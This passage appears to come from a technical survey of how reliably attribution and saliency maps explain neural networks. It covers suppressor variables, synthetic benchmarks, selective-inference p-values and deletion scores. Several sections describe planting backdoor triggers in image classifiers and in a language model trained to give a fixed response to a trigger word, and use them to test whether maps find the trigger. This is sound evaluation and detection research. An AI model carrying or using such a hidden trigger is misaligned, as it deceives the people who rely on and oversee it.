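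SHAP can still give the suppressor x₂ a nonzero score when absent features are drawn from matching data. Suppose s and d are normally distributed with a mean of zero and equal variances. The best guess for the signal is 2 if we know only that x₁ = 4, and 0 if we know only that x₂ = 3. SHAP then gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5, so x₂ still gets a quarter of the total absolute score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for a similar two-feature problem and finds that several methods can't give the suppressor a score of zero when the features are correlated. Its results for SHAP varied especially widely with the value function.

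For a linear model, one remedy is to score each feature by its covariance with the output rather than by its weight. The output here is s, so x₂'s score is the covariance of d and s, which is zero. Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, extends this to nonlinear models. It fits a linear model near the input, as LIME does, and then measures how each feature varies with that model's output in nearby training examples.

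They tested PatternLocal on a three-feature problem in which x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) solves it perfectly, but its gradient with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is rarely zero. PatternLocal reduced the average score of x₃ to almost zero in a simulation of 2,500 examples. But their proof that this score is exactly zero uses covariances from the whole dataset, so the proof holds only if the neighbourhood is very wide. On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal consistently did better than the other methods they tried.

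### Is it wrong to give the noise credit?

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one statistically associated with the target. By this definition, any credit for x₂ is a false positive. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) defends the definition by considering what people want from explanations. Someone who sees a model give weight to a protected characteristic may think the model discriminates, when it may only be removing that characteristic's influence from other features. An explanation may also suggest changing a suppressor, which would not affect the target in the real world.

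In contrast, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, judge a map against what the model uses. If a model outputs x₁ − x₂, lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 while x₁ stays at 4 raises the output from 1 to 2, so a map that left out x₂ would hide an input that affects the result. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, likewise argue that a map should reflect the model and not what a user expects. By that standard, a map that highlights the metal token in an X-ray is correct if the network relies on the token, even if a doctor thinks the map is bad.

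Both sides can agree on every fact about x₁ − x₂ and still report different error rates, because they are answering different questions.

| Question, for signal 1 and noise 3 | Relevant features | Share of absolute score that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What does the output depend on? | x₁ and x₂ | 0% |
| What is associated with the target by itself? | x₁ | 43% |
| What adds information about the target once the other feature is known? | x₁ and x₂ | 0% |

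An engineer who wants to know what could break the model needs to know which features it uses. A scientist looking for signs of a disease will often need to know which features are associated with the disease. If they assume the map shows this, they could waste years on a suppressor, a feature that improves the model's predictions but isn't itself associated with the disease. XAI-TRIS counts highlighted features as errors when they have no association with the target, so some of these "errors" may correctly highlight background pixels that the network uses.

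A network may also use only some of the planted features. Suppose it recognises a T of 256 pixels from a single block of 64. A map of that block and a map of the whole T would both get a perfect importance mass accuracy of 1, although 75% of the pixels highlighted in the second map have no effect on the output. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and chose that score partly because it doesn't penalise a map for leaving out pixels. However, the score can't detect when a map highlights parts of the shape that the network ignores.

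### A watermark that some networks learned

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps show if a network has learned a shortcut. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each did, so the watermark did not help tell them apart. A third version had no watermarks.

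The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability that a random dog gets a higher dog score than a random cat, was 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and divided the maps' average score in the watermarked area by their average over the whole image.

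Every method highlighted the watermark for every network, even those trained on images without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge filter.

A map that highlights the watermark can be faithful, because even the networks trained without watermarks depended on it to some extent. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one. But an auditor with one of these maps couldn't tell whether the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs. This also casts doubt on well-known successes, such as a map that exposed a classifier's reliance on a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, since the map might have highlighted the watermark even without that reliance.

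### Rules that involve several objects

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) notes that several benchmarks for tabular data fix the relevant features once for the whole dataset. In SMERF, Kim and colleagues' benchmark, the relevant features change from image to image. The images are black, with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. This gives twelve combinations.

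Kim and colleagues trained networks on seven rules. Two are simple, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five involve several objects. In one, the answer depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter otherwise. The researchers checked that each network had learned its rule by testing it on new images of every combination. These tests show that an irrelevant letter doesn't change the network's answer, though it could still slightly affect the class score.

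The main measure was the share of a map's total score on the relevant objects, and a share above 50% counted as a success. Under the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. One version of DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a baseline input, was the only method to succeed on every combination with both relevant and irrelevant objects.

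All the methods did worse under the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT barely reached 50% on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. Only one pairing of a method with a complex rule succeeded on every combination. Integrated Gradients maps highlighted almost every object under every rule, so a viewer couldn't have told which rule the network followed.

Adding irrelevant objects lowered the scores even when the rule stayed the same. Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. With these backgrounds, far less than 50% of the highlighting fell on relevant objects in each method's worst combination, even under the simple rules.

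### Networks built by hand

To avoid doubt about what training had produced, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand in *XAI-Units*. They gave each network one kind of behaviour and calculated the correct scores mostly by setting inputs to zero. The table gives each method's mean squared error, where 0 is perfect. Errors are comparable within a column but not between columns.

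| Method | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Zero is meaningful | Logical AND | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
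| LIME (no penalty) | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Gradient times input did badly when zero was a meaningful value, such as a heart rate of zero, because it gives every zero input a score of zero. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them probably comes from how they approximate those values, not from the values themselves.

The cancelling features show why Shapley sampling can have an advantage. In ReLU(x − 100c), for example, c = 1 switches off the effect of x. At x = 3 and c = 1 the output is zero, as it is all along the line from the baseline (0, 0), so Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero. Shapley values average over both orders of adding the features. Adding x first raises the output to 3, and adding c then returns it to zero. Adding c first keeps the output at zero throughout, so the average scores are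 1.5 for x and −1.5 for c. Lee and colleagues count both features as relevant, although together they leave the output at its baseline value of zero.

One of the failures came from software. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to every class score, so the softmax step cancels them out and they can't affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this network when run with the default settings of Captum, a popular software library. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to zero.

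They also trained image networks on shapes and dinosaurs in front of textured backgrounds. When the background was uninformative, 94–96% of a convolutional network's attribution was inside the shape, compared with 68–71% of a vision transformer's. Because these networks were trained rather than built by hand, we can't be sure which features they used, and the transformer may really have depended more on the background.

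Their largest test used a language model with about a billion parameters, trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. Removing one word at a time put 100% of the attribution on the trigger. Shapley sampling put 67% there, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. In a version of the model that responded less reliably, no method put more than 8% on the trigger.

In *BEAM*, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) built image classifiers by hand, including a vision transformer, and found that maps can highlight every instance of an object when only some contribute to the output. The methods also failed to explain images that belong to a class because something is missing. Benchmarks handle absence inconsistently. XAI-TRIS marks the empty place where a shape would have been, but in SMERF the objects appear in random places, so there is no particular place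 to mark.

### Backdoors in larger networks

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) introduces BackX, a benchmark that plants backdoors in standard image networks. It adds a trigger pattern to some of the training images, usually 10%, and relabels them as one target class. A 34-layer network trained this way on ImageNet gave the target class for 99.8% of images with the trigger. Its accuracy on clean images was 71.7%, compared with 72.4% for a network without the backdoor.

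Yang and colleagues test a map by replacing its highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the clean original. If the map has found the trigger, the network should go back to its normal answer. They measure the share of images that still get the target class after this repair, as well as trigger recall, which is the share of the trigger's pixels that the map selected. If the map selects exactly as many pixels as the trigger has, a recall of 70% also means that 30% of the selected pixels are outside the trigger. Recall can underrate a map if the network needs only part of the trigger, but the repair test avoids this problem.

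One study compared nine methods on three image collections and reported the scores as curves. Methods based on gradients or on integrating them generally did better than Grad-CAM and a related method, FullGrad. SmoothGrad and AGI, a variant of Integrated Gradients, located the trigger best, while the integration methods gave steadier results across collections. Making the trigger more visible didn't make it easier to locate with the maps.

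These results come from favourable settings. Yang and colleagues used absolute values for gradient methods, because doing so consistently gave better results, and kept the signs for the others. They also explained probabilities with Grad-CAM and FullGrad, and class scores with the other methods. Someone who uses a library's defaults may get worse results.

### Small shapes on crowded pages

Small objects are an obvious problem for coarse maps. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, some of them tiny, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Each shape was either filled or empty, which gave six classes, all with the same backgrounds. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers scored each map by its cosine similarity to the true outline or area of the shape.

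If a shape of 100 pixels lies inside one cell of a 7 by 7 grid on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the cell covers 1,024 pixels. Even a map that highlights only this cell has a cosine similarity of √(100/1,024) = 0.31 to the true shape, and about 90% of its highlighted area is wrong. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore took their class activation maps from an early layer with a finer grid. Such maps are noisy, so they also propose RefineCAM, which multiplies maps from several layers and keeps only what is bright in all of them. It can't recover a region that any one of the maps has missed.

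They used the shapes mainly to judge scores that work without a known answer. They tested RefineCAM on ImageNet with one of those scores, so the test doesn't give an error rate against known shapes.

Domeniconi and colleagues count any credit given to the background as an error, because the background doesn't predict the class. The suppressor example shows that this doesn't follow. A network may need the pixels around an empty circle to separate the circle's outline from the clutter, even if those pixels are equally common in every class. High accuracy shows that the network can recognise the shapes, but not that it ignores the background.

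### Do the results carry over to real networks?

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, used networks that other people had trained on ImageNet and put the uncertainty into the test images instead. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from the class that the map was about and two from other classes. Positive scores on the other two photographs counted as false positives and negative scores there as true negatives. Specificity was then

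total negative score / (total negative score + total positive score)

on those two photographs, ignoring signs in the totals. Over 10,000 such mosaics, the best method's average specificity for a 50-layer network was below 0.6, where random signs would give 0.5. That corresponds to a false positive rate above 40%, but it is a share of score and not of area. It also rewards negative scores on photographs that may simply be irrelevant, for which the right score would be zero. The classes can share features too, as two breeds of mountain dog do.

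The ranking of methods doesn't carry over well from one benchmark to another. Integrated Gradients was among the better methods in SMERF, but it was close to chance on the mosaics and came last on the language model with the trigger word. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did badly in SMERF, but SmoothGrad was one of the best methods in BackX. A high rank in one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on a different network or task.

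Kim and colleagues suggest treating synthetic results as a rough upper limit on how well a method will work in practice, and the drop they saw with stadium backgrounds supports this. But Clark and colleagues warn that a benchmark like XAI-TRIS may be too strict and lead people to reject a method that suits their purpose. Clark and colleagues also used small networks, and in the rigid problem they had to make the shapes unusually prominent to get accurate classifiers. Even the largest networks in these tests, a 101-layer image classifier and the language model with a billion parameters, are much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

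Someone who needs an error rate for a particular network could plant a trigger in a copy of it, as in BackX, and check how often the maps highlight the trigger. A map that misses a trigger controlling almost every answer is unlikely to be reliable for subtler features. Highlighting the trigger is weaker evidence that a map is reliable, because a real disease or shortcut rarely affects the output so strongly.

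## Can a statistical test control the error rate of a single map?

Benchmarks with planted answers give error rates for a method over many images, but a doctor usually has one image and one map. Statisticians have developed tests that attach a p-value to the highlighted region of a single map. These tests control an error rate, but for most of them it is the rate of mistakes about the image rather than about the network.

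### Selection bias

Suppose an image contains only noise, and an analyst tests 100 separate regions for unusual brightness at the 5% level. If the regions are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If a program instead picks out the most extreme region and the analyst tests only that one, it will still pass 99.4% of the time. This selection bias is also called double-dipping, because the analysis uses the same data to choose the region and to test it.

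Attribution maps select regions in a similar way. If noise makes part of a scan look slightly like a tumour, the network may respond to it and the map may highlight it. A test on the same scan will then find the same noise. The usual remedy is to choose the hypothesis with one half of the data and test it on the other half. But a map explains a single input, which leaves no separate data for the test, as Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*.

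A Bonferroni correction would have to cover every region the map could have highlighted. An image of n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions. Even an 8 by 8 image has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a region would need a p-value below 3 × 10⁻²¹ to be significant at the 5% level. The test would make almost no false discoveries, but only because almost no regions would pass this threshold.

### Conditioning on the selection

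Selective inference corrects the bias by comparing the result only with cases in which the map picks the same region. For example, let Z be the difference in brightness between a region and its surroundings, scaled so that Z has a standard normal distribution when the image is pure noise. Suppose the map highlights the region only if Z is above 1.5, and the measured Z is 2.0.

The ordinary two-sided p-value for Z = 2.0 is 0.046, which looks significant only because it ignores that nobody would have tested the region if Z had been below 1.5. Noise exceeds 1.5 about 6.7% of the time and 2.0 about 2.3% of the time, so the selective p-value is 0.023/0.067 = 0.34. With the ordinary test, 37% of the highlighted noise regions would be significant. The selective test requires a Z of at least 2.71, which only 5% of them reach.

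Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, worked out how to do this for class activation maps. They treat the image as

X = s + ε

where s is the true signal and ε is Gaussian noise, independent from pixel to pixel and with a known standard deviation σ. A reference image, such as a scan of a healthy person, has the same form. The salient region M consists of all pixels whose CAM score is at least some threshold τ. The null hypothesis is that the true signals of the two images have the same average over M, and the test statistic is the measured difference:

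T = (average of X over M) − (average of the reference over M)

If M were fixed in advance, T would be normally distributed under the null hypothesis, with mean zero and variance 2σ²/|M|, where |M| is the number of pixels in the region. But M depends on the noise in X, so Miwa and colleagues consider only noise that leads to the same M.

Finding all such noise would mean searching a space with thousands of dimensions. They therefore also hold fixed everything about the two images except T, which leaves a single line to search. Moving along it by one unit adds ½ to every pixel of the image in M and subtracts ½ from the matching pixels of the reference. At each point z on the line, the program checks whether the network would still highlight exactly M. In networks built from convolutions, ReLUs and similar operations, each pixel's CAM score changes along the line in straight segments, so the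 program can solve for the points where it crosses τ. Let 𝒵 be the set of points that give the same region. The selective p-value is then

p = P(|Z| ≥ |T observed|, given that Z is in 𝒵)

where Z has the normal distribution that T would have without selection. If the null hypothesis is true, p is at or below 0.05 in exactly 5% of the cases in which the map selects M. Restricting the search to a line doesn't spoil this guarantee. The rate is 5% on every such line, so it is also 5% overall.

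The set 𝒵 can consist of several separate pieces, and the p-value can change if the program misses some of them. Suppose that, in units of one standard deviation, the map picks the same region for z between −0.5 and 1 and again between 2.5 and 4, and the observed value is 3. Using both pieces gives a p-value of 0.002, while using only the piece that contains the observed value gives 0.21. Using only that piece is called over-conditioning. It still controls false positives, but it misses more real differences.

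### Brain scans with and without tumours

Miwa and colleagues applied their test to brain scans. In one scan without a tumour, the map highlighted a region for which the ordinary p-value was 0.00 after rounding and the selective p-value was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. The table gives four more of their examples, two of which use a stricter null hypothesis, that every pixel in the region has the same true value in both images.

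| Scan | What the test compares | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour | Averages | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Tumour | Averages | 0.00 | 0.0002 |
| No tumour | Every pixel | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Tumour | Every pixel | 0.00 | 0.0015 |

In tests on 1,000 generated images of pure noise at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels, the selective test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%, and the ordinary test did not. A second experiment added a real signal to 256-pixel images, at strengths from one to four times the standard deviation of the noise. The selective test detected the signal more often than over-conditioning did at every strength, and the Bonferroni correction detected it least often.

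The evidence from real scans is weaker because it consists of individual examples. A p-value of 0.43 means only that this test detected no difference, so the region may still be unhealthy. No two healthy brains are identical, so the null hypothesis is rarely exactly true. If the noise were low enough, the test would detect significant differences in ordinary anatomy.

### Attention maps and brain waves

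Vision transformers need a different search, because their attention weights don't change in straight segments. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, calculate the attention map at a series of points along the line, taking smaller steps where a pixel's attention is close to the threshold. They prove that the error in the p-value vanishes as the steps shrink and the search covers more of the line, provided the step sizes are based on a correct limit on how fast the attention can change. In practice the program estimates that limit with rules of thumb, so the guarantee is approximate.

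Their null hypothesis, which needs no reference image, is that the average true brightness is the same inside and outside the highlighted region. For a brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.000 and the selective one was 0.801. For a scan with a tumour, both were 0.000. On simulated noise, the selective test kept the false positive rate at 5% for transformers with between 53,200 and 12.7 million parameters.

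Shiraishi and colleagues also tried shuffling the pixels 1,000 times and rerunning the network on each shuffled image. This permutation test failed to control the false positive rate. A likely reason is that some of their simulations had correlated noise, and shuffling destroys the correlation.

Nishino and colleagues extended selective inference to graph neural networks, which process data as nodes joined by edges. They used EEG recordings, in which 28 sensors on the scalp measured voltage for one second after a person saw an image. They cut each sensor's recording into ten segments, which gave 280 nodes. Some images were targets that the person was looking for, and such targets are known to cause a positive shift in voltage.

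The test compares the average voltage of two groups of nodes, those with a scaled CAM score above 0.7 and those scoring 0.3 or less. The ordinary p-values tended to be small even for recordings with little or no shift. The selective p-values were generally large for those recordings and small for the ones with a shift. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the paper's examples are clear.) The selective test also controlled the false positive rate on 1,000 recordings of pure noise, which Nishino and colleagues generated with correlations estimated from the real EEG data.

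### Pathology slides

Pathology slides are so large that networks process them in patches. In a common design, the network gives each patch an attention score, and software displays the high-scoring patches as the explanation for the network's diagnosis. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) tests whether each of these patches differs from normal tissue. Normal tissue varies a lot, so the program finds the normal patches in a reference collection that are most similar to the selected patch, then compares the selected patch with the most central of them.

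Using the data to select patches that stand out makes the differences look too large, while using the data to choose a similar reference makes them look too small. In the standard simulations, the choice of reference mattered more, so the ordinary test produced too few false positives. It produced far too many when only patches above the 99.99th percentile of normal attention scores were tested. The selective test's false positive rate stayed close to 5% in both cases.

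Hashimoto and colleagues then used lymph node slides from one medical centre. The test set had 30 normal slides and 9 with large tumours. The table shows the proportion of high-attention patches that each method found significantly different from normal tissue.

| Method | 297 patches from normal slides | 1,962 patches from tumour slides |
|---|---|---|
| Selective test with the full search | 0.037 | 0.570 |
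| Over-conditioning | 0.037 | 0.468 |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.000 | 0.117 |

Hashimoto and colleagues treat these proportions as stand-ins for the false positive rate and the power, because nobody knows which pairs of patches truly differ. Tumour slides also contain healthy tissue, so 0.570 is not the share of tumour patches that the test detected. Significant results for healthy patches on those slides would also raise the figure. The 0.037 is 11 patches out of 297, which would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 6.5% even if the patches were independent.

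The 5% rate applies to each patch separately, and the normal slides had about ten high-attention patches each. If the patches were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 40% of normal slides would have at least one patch wrongly marked as significant. A pathologist who wants a low error rate for the whole slide must also correct for the number of patches.

### What a significant region means

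In all of these tests, the network's only role is to choose the region. The null hypothesis is about the content of the image, so a region can be significant even if the network did not rely on it. For example, Grad-CAM highlighted the strip that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network could not use, and that strip contained an animal. Comparing the strip with an empty background would give a tiny p-value because of the animal.

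A test can also make the opposite error and miss a feature the network uses. Suppose the network recognises a texture in which pixels alternate between 0 and 2, and the reference is a uniform grey of 1. Both have an average of 1, so a test that compares averages would find no difference, even if the network's answer depended entirely on the texture.

Nishino and colleagues stress that their guarantee requires no assumptions about how the network was trained. The test is therefore widely applicable, but its false positive rate would still be 5% for a network with random weights, so a small p-value is not evidence that the network has learned anything. Shiraishi and colleagues describe their p-values as evidence about the transformer's decision-making, but a difference in brightness between two parts of an image is not enough to support that.

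A p-value of this kind is more useful to someone who uses the map to find places to check. For example, a pathologist may want to know whether a highlighted patch really differs from normal tissue, regardless of how the network used it.

### Noise and computing cost

The guarantees depend on the noise being Gaussian and on knowing its size. In the earlier example, where the map highlights a region when Z is above 1.5, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 11% if the noise is 20% stronger than the analyst assumed.

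Shiraishi and colleagues tried five kinds of noise that deviated slightly from a Gaussian distribution. The false positive rate was a little above the intended level for three of them and below it for one. For the fifth, a skewed distribution, the test seemed to lose control of the rate. Nishino and colleagues tried the same five kinds with larger deviations, and their test kept the rate close to the intended level. An analyst probably can't assume that a robustness result for one kind of network or data will hold for another.

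The pathology application relies on stronger assumptions. Its inputs are lists of 192 numbers that a separate network calculates from the pixels of each patch. The test assumes that these numbers vary independently and by equal amounts. Hashimoto and colleagues estimated that amount from 11 normal slides, and they acknowledge that their proofs don't cover the uncertainty in the estimate.

The test also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to rerun the network many times along the line. Earlier software searched from 20 standard deviations below zero to 20 above. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, showed how to stop the search sooner. At any point, the program can calculate the lowest and highest p-values that the unsearched parts of the line would allow.

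In the earlier case, 𝒵 has two pieces and the observed value is 3. Suppose the program has searched only from 0 to 4 and found that the map picks the same region from 0 to 1 and from 2.5 to 4. The p-value is lowest if 𝒵 also contains every unsearched point closer to zero than the observed value and no unsearched point further out. It is highest if the reverse is true. The p-value must therefore lie between 0.0016 and 0.0077. Both bounds are below 0.05, so the program can stop and report a significant result. In simulations, this method was always faster than the full search, and it had the same power unless the user accepted a rough p-value.

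The amount of computation still grows with the size of the network and the image. The simulated images in these papers had at most 4,096 pixels, while a typical ImageNet classifier takes images of about 50,000 pixels.

### Replacing features and rerunning the network

Other tests do concern the model. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) replace a feature with uninformative substitutes and test whether the original prediction differs significantly from what would be expected with the substitutes. They propose a version that provably controls the false discovery rate but is not yet practical for large problems. They also propose an approximate version that works on real data, which they applied to image and language models.

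In a simple test of this kind, a program replaces one patch of an X-ray with each of 99 plausible alternatives that fit the rest of the picture. Suppose the network gives the original X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.9. If two of the altered X-rays score 0.9 or more, the p-value is (1 + 2)/(1 + 99) = 0.03. If the network ignores the patch, all 99 altered X-rays score 0.9, so the p-value is 1 and the patch can't be significant.

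A patch that the network uses can still fail to reach significance. If the patch and its substitutes all show ordinary healthy lung, replacing it will hardly change the score, even though a shadow there would have changed it a great deal. The test therefore measures whether the actual content of the patch had an unusual effect on the output. It doesn't require Gaussian noise. The substitutes must be realistic, however, because blur or visible edges may change the score on their own.

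Here too, testing many patches requires a correction. One option is to control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of highlighted features that are irrelevant. This doesn't require knowing the base rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard method. Given the p-values of m features, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then highlights the k features with the smallest p-values.

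| Patch | p-value | Limit (0.05 × k/5) | Highlighted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | 0.01 | Yes |
| B | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C | 0.021 | 0.03 | Yes |
| D | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| E | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without a correction, four of the five patches would pass at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.01 for each patch, and only patch A would pass. The guarantee of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but neighbouring patches may not meet either condition.

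Even a valid guarantee only limits the average error rate over many maps. In a particular map, the share of wrong highlights could be anything from none to all. For example, if no patch in an image matters, every highlighted patch is wrong, and a 5% false discovery rate means only that the test will highlight anything in such an image at most 5% of the time.

Miwa and colleagues object that this approach has to limit the number of regions it tests. Burns and colleagues used regions chosen by a human expert or an object detector, which brings back selection bias if the choice depended on the image. Dividing every image into the same grid, chosen before seeing the images, avoids this bias. A 7-by-7 grid needs only 49 tests, although a small lesion may share its patch with a lot of irrelevant tissue.

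### Testing Shapley values and rankings

Shapley values are also built from testable comparisons. Each term in the SHAP formula is the effect of adding feature i to a set S of features. The corresponding null hypothesis is that, once the features in S are fixed, also fixing feature i does not change the distribution of outputs, which is a form of conditional independence.

Testing the terms separately can reveal effects that cancel out in the final score. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' example, x₁ had a SHAP score of zero because its two terms were −1 and 1. A test of either term could detect that x₁ matters. But with 20 features, each feature has 524,288 terms, so an analyst has to choose a few in advance or correct for that many tests.

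Rankings of features need error control too, because software usually estimates SHAP scores from a sample. Suppose two features have estimated scores of 0.30 and 0.25, each with an independent standard error of 0.03. The difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.042, which gives a p-value of 0.24. The estimates therefore don't establish which feature has the higher score, although a bar chart would show one above the other.

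With about 2.8 times as many samples, the same difference would be significant at the 5% level. But a ranking of ten features involves 45 pairs, and with a Bonferroni correction for all of them, separating these two would take nearly eight times the original number of samples. Selection bias also affects rankings. If ten features are equally important, one will still come first in the sample, and its estimated score will probably be too high.

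Taking more samples reduces only the error in estimating the scores for one model, one input and one definition of an absent feature. It doesn't remove the conflict that Caraker and colleagues found between equally good models.

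## Do the scores used to rank maps measure faithfulness?

For ordinary photographs, nobody knows which pixels a network's output depends on, so researchers rank attribution methods with indirect scores. Most of these scores check for a property that a faithful map should have, for example that removing the highest-scoring pixels lowers the output. Benchmarks with planted features don't need indirect scores, but they work only on specially prepared networks or images.

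### Deletion and insertion

The deletion score removes pixels in the map's order of importance and records the network's output after each step. The insertion score starts with a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define both as averages over N steps:

deletion = (1/N) · Σₖ f(x with its top k pixels removed)

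insertion = (1/N) · Σₖ f(blank image with the top k pixels of x restored)

Here f is the predicted probability of the class. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

For example, a network might give "dog" a probability of 0.9 for an image with four patches and 0.1 for a blank image. One map might rank the patches A, B, C, D and another D, C, B, A.

| Probability of "dog" after each step | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Average |
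|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, order A, B, C, D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Deletion, order D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Insertion, order A, B, C, D | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Insertion, order D, C, B, A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.40 |

The map that starts with A does better on both scores. The scores depend only on the order of the patches, so a map with the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one with the values 100, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, although they would look very different on screen.

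Both scores take for granted that the output changes because the network has lost or gained evidence.

### Lost evidence or damage?

An image with a third of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in a typical training set, so training did little to determine how the network responds to it. The probability of "dog" may fall because the dog's face is gone, or because the grey pixels have disrupted the network's processing of the rest of the image. This is called the out-of-distribution objection.

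The damage also depends on the shape of the removed area. Grad-CAM usually highlights a compact block, while a gradient map highlights thousands of scattered pixels. Removing scattered pixels creates sharp edges all over the picture, which may lower the output more even if the pixels matter less.

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) limits the damage by removing at most 15% of the pixels for the deletion score. It also describes the drawbacks of three ways to replace the removed pixels. A constant colour barely changes a pixel that was already close to that colour, and a large area of one colour can preserve some spatial information. Random noise destroys more information but adds even more sharp edges. Blur adds fewer sharp edges but may leave some of the evidence in place.

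The choice of fill can reverse a ranking even when there is no damage. Suppose a simple network recognises a black dog with a white collar by calculating 3(1 − x₁) + x₂, where x₁ is the brightness of the fur, x₂ is the brightness of the collar, black is 0 and white is 1. The score for the original image is 3 + 1 = 4.

| Fill | Fall after removing the fur | Fall after removing the collar |
|---|---|---|
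| Black (0) | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1) | 3 | 0 |

When removed pixels are filled with black, the map that ranks the collar first scores better than the one that ranks the fur first. Filling them with grey or white reverses the result, even though the network is the same, because the fill colour changes what it means to remove a pixel.

### An adversarial fill

In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) propose a fill that depends on the network. Their method, Adversarial Information Masking, first makes an adversarial copy of the input. In ten steps, it changes every feature slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, within a fixed limit. They set the limit so that accuracy drops to about chance when the adversarial copy replaces the whole input. The method then "removes" a feature by replacing its value with the one from this copy.

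Hsieh and colleagues compared this fill with zeros and with interpolation from neighbouring features on nine datasets of images, sounds and EEG recordings. For each fill, they chose the attribution method that seemed most faithful.

| Input | Best with adversarial fill | Best with interpolation | Best with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Audio waveforms | Gradient (absolute) | Integrated Gradients (absolute) | Integrated Gradients (absolute) |
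| Audio spectrograms | SmoothGrad (absolute) | Gradient (signed) | SmoothGrad (signed) |
| EEG, by sensor | SmoothGrad (squared) | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, by time | SmoothGrad (squared) | Gradient times input (absolute) | Integrated Gradients |
| EEG, by frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

The adversarial fill never picked the same winner as either of the others. For spectrograms, it ranked their winners among the least faithful methods.

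This is good evidence that the fill matters, but it doesn't establish which fill is right. An adversarial copy is also an unusual input, since it is designed to make the network fail. The program uses gradients to make it, so the test may favour maps that use gradients in a similar way. Hsieh and colleagues leave tests with known relevant features to future work.

### Retraining after removal

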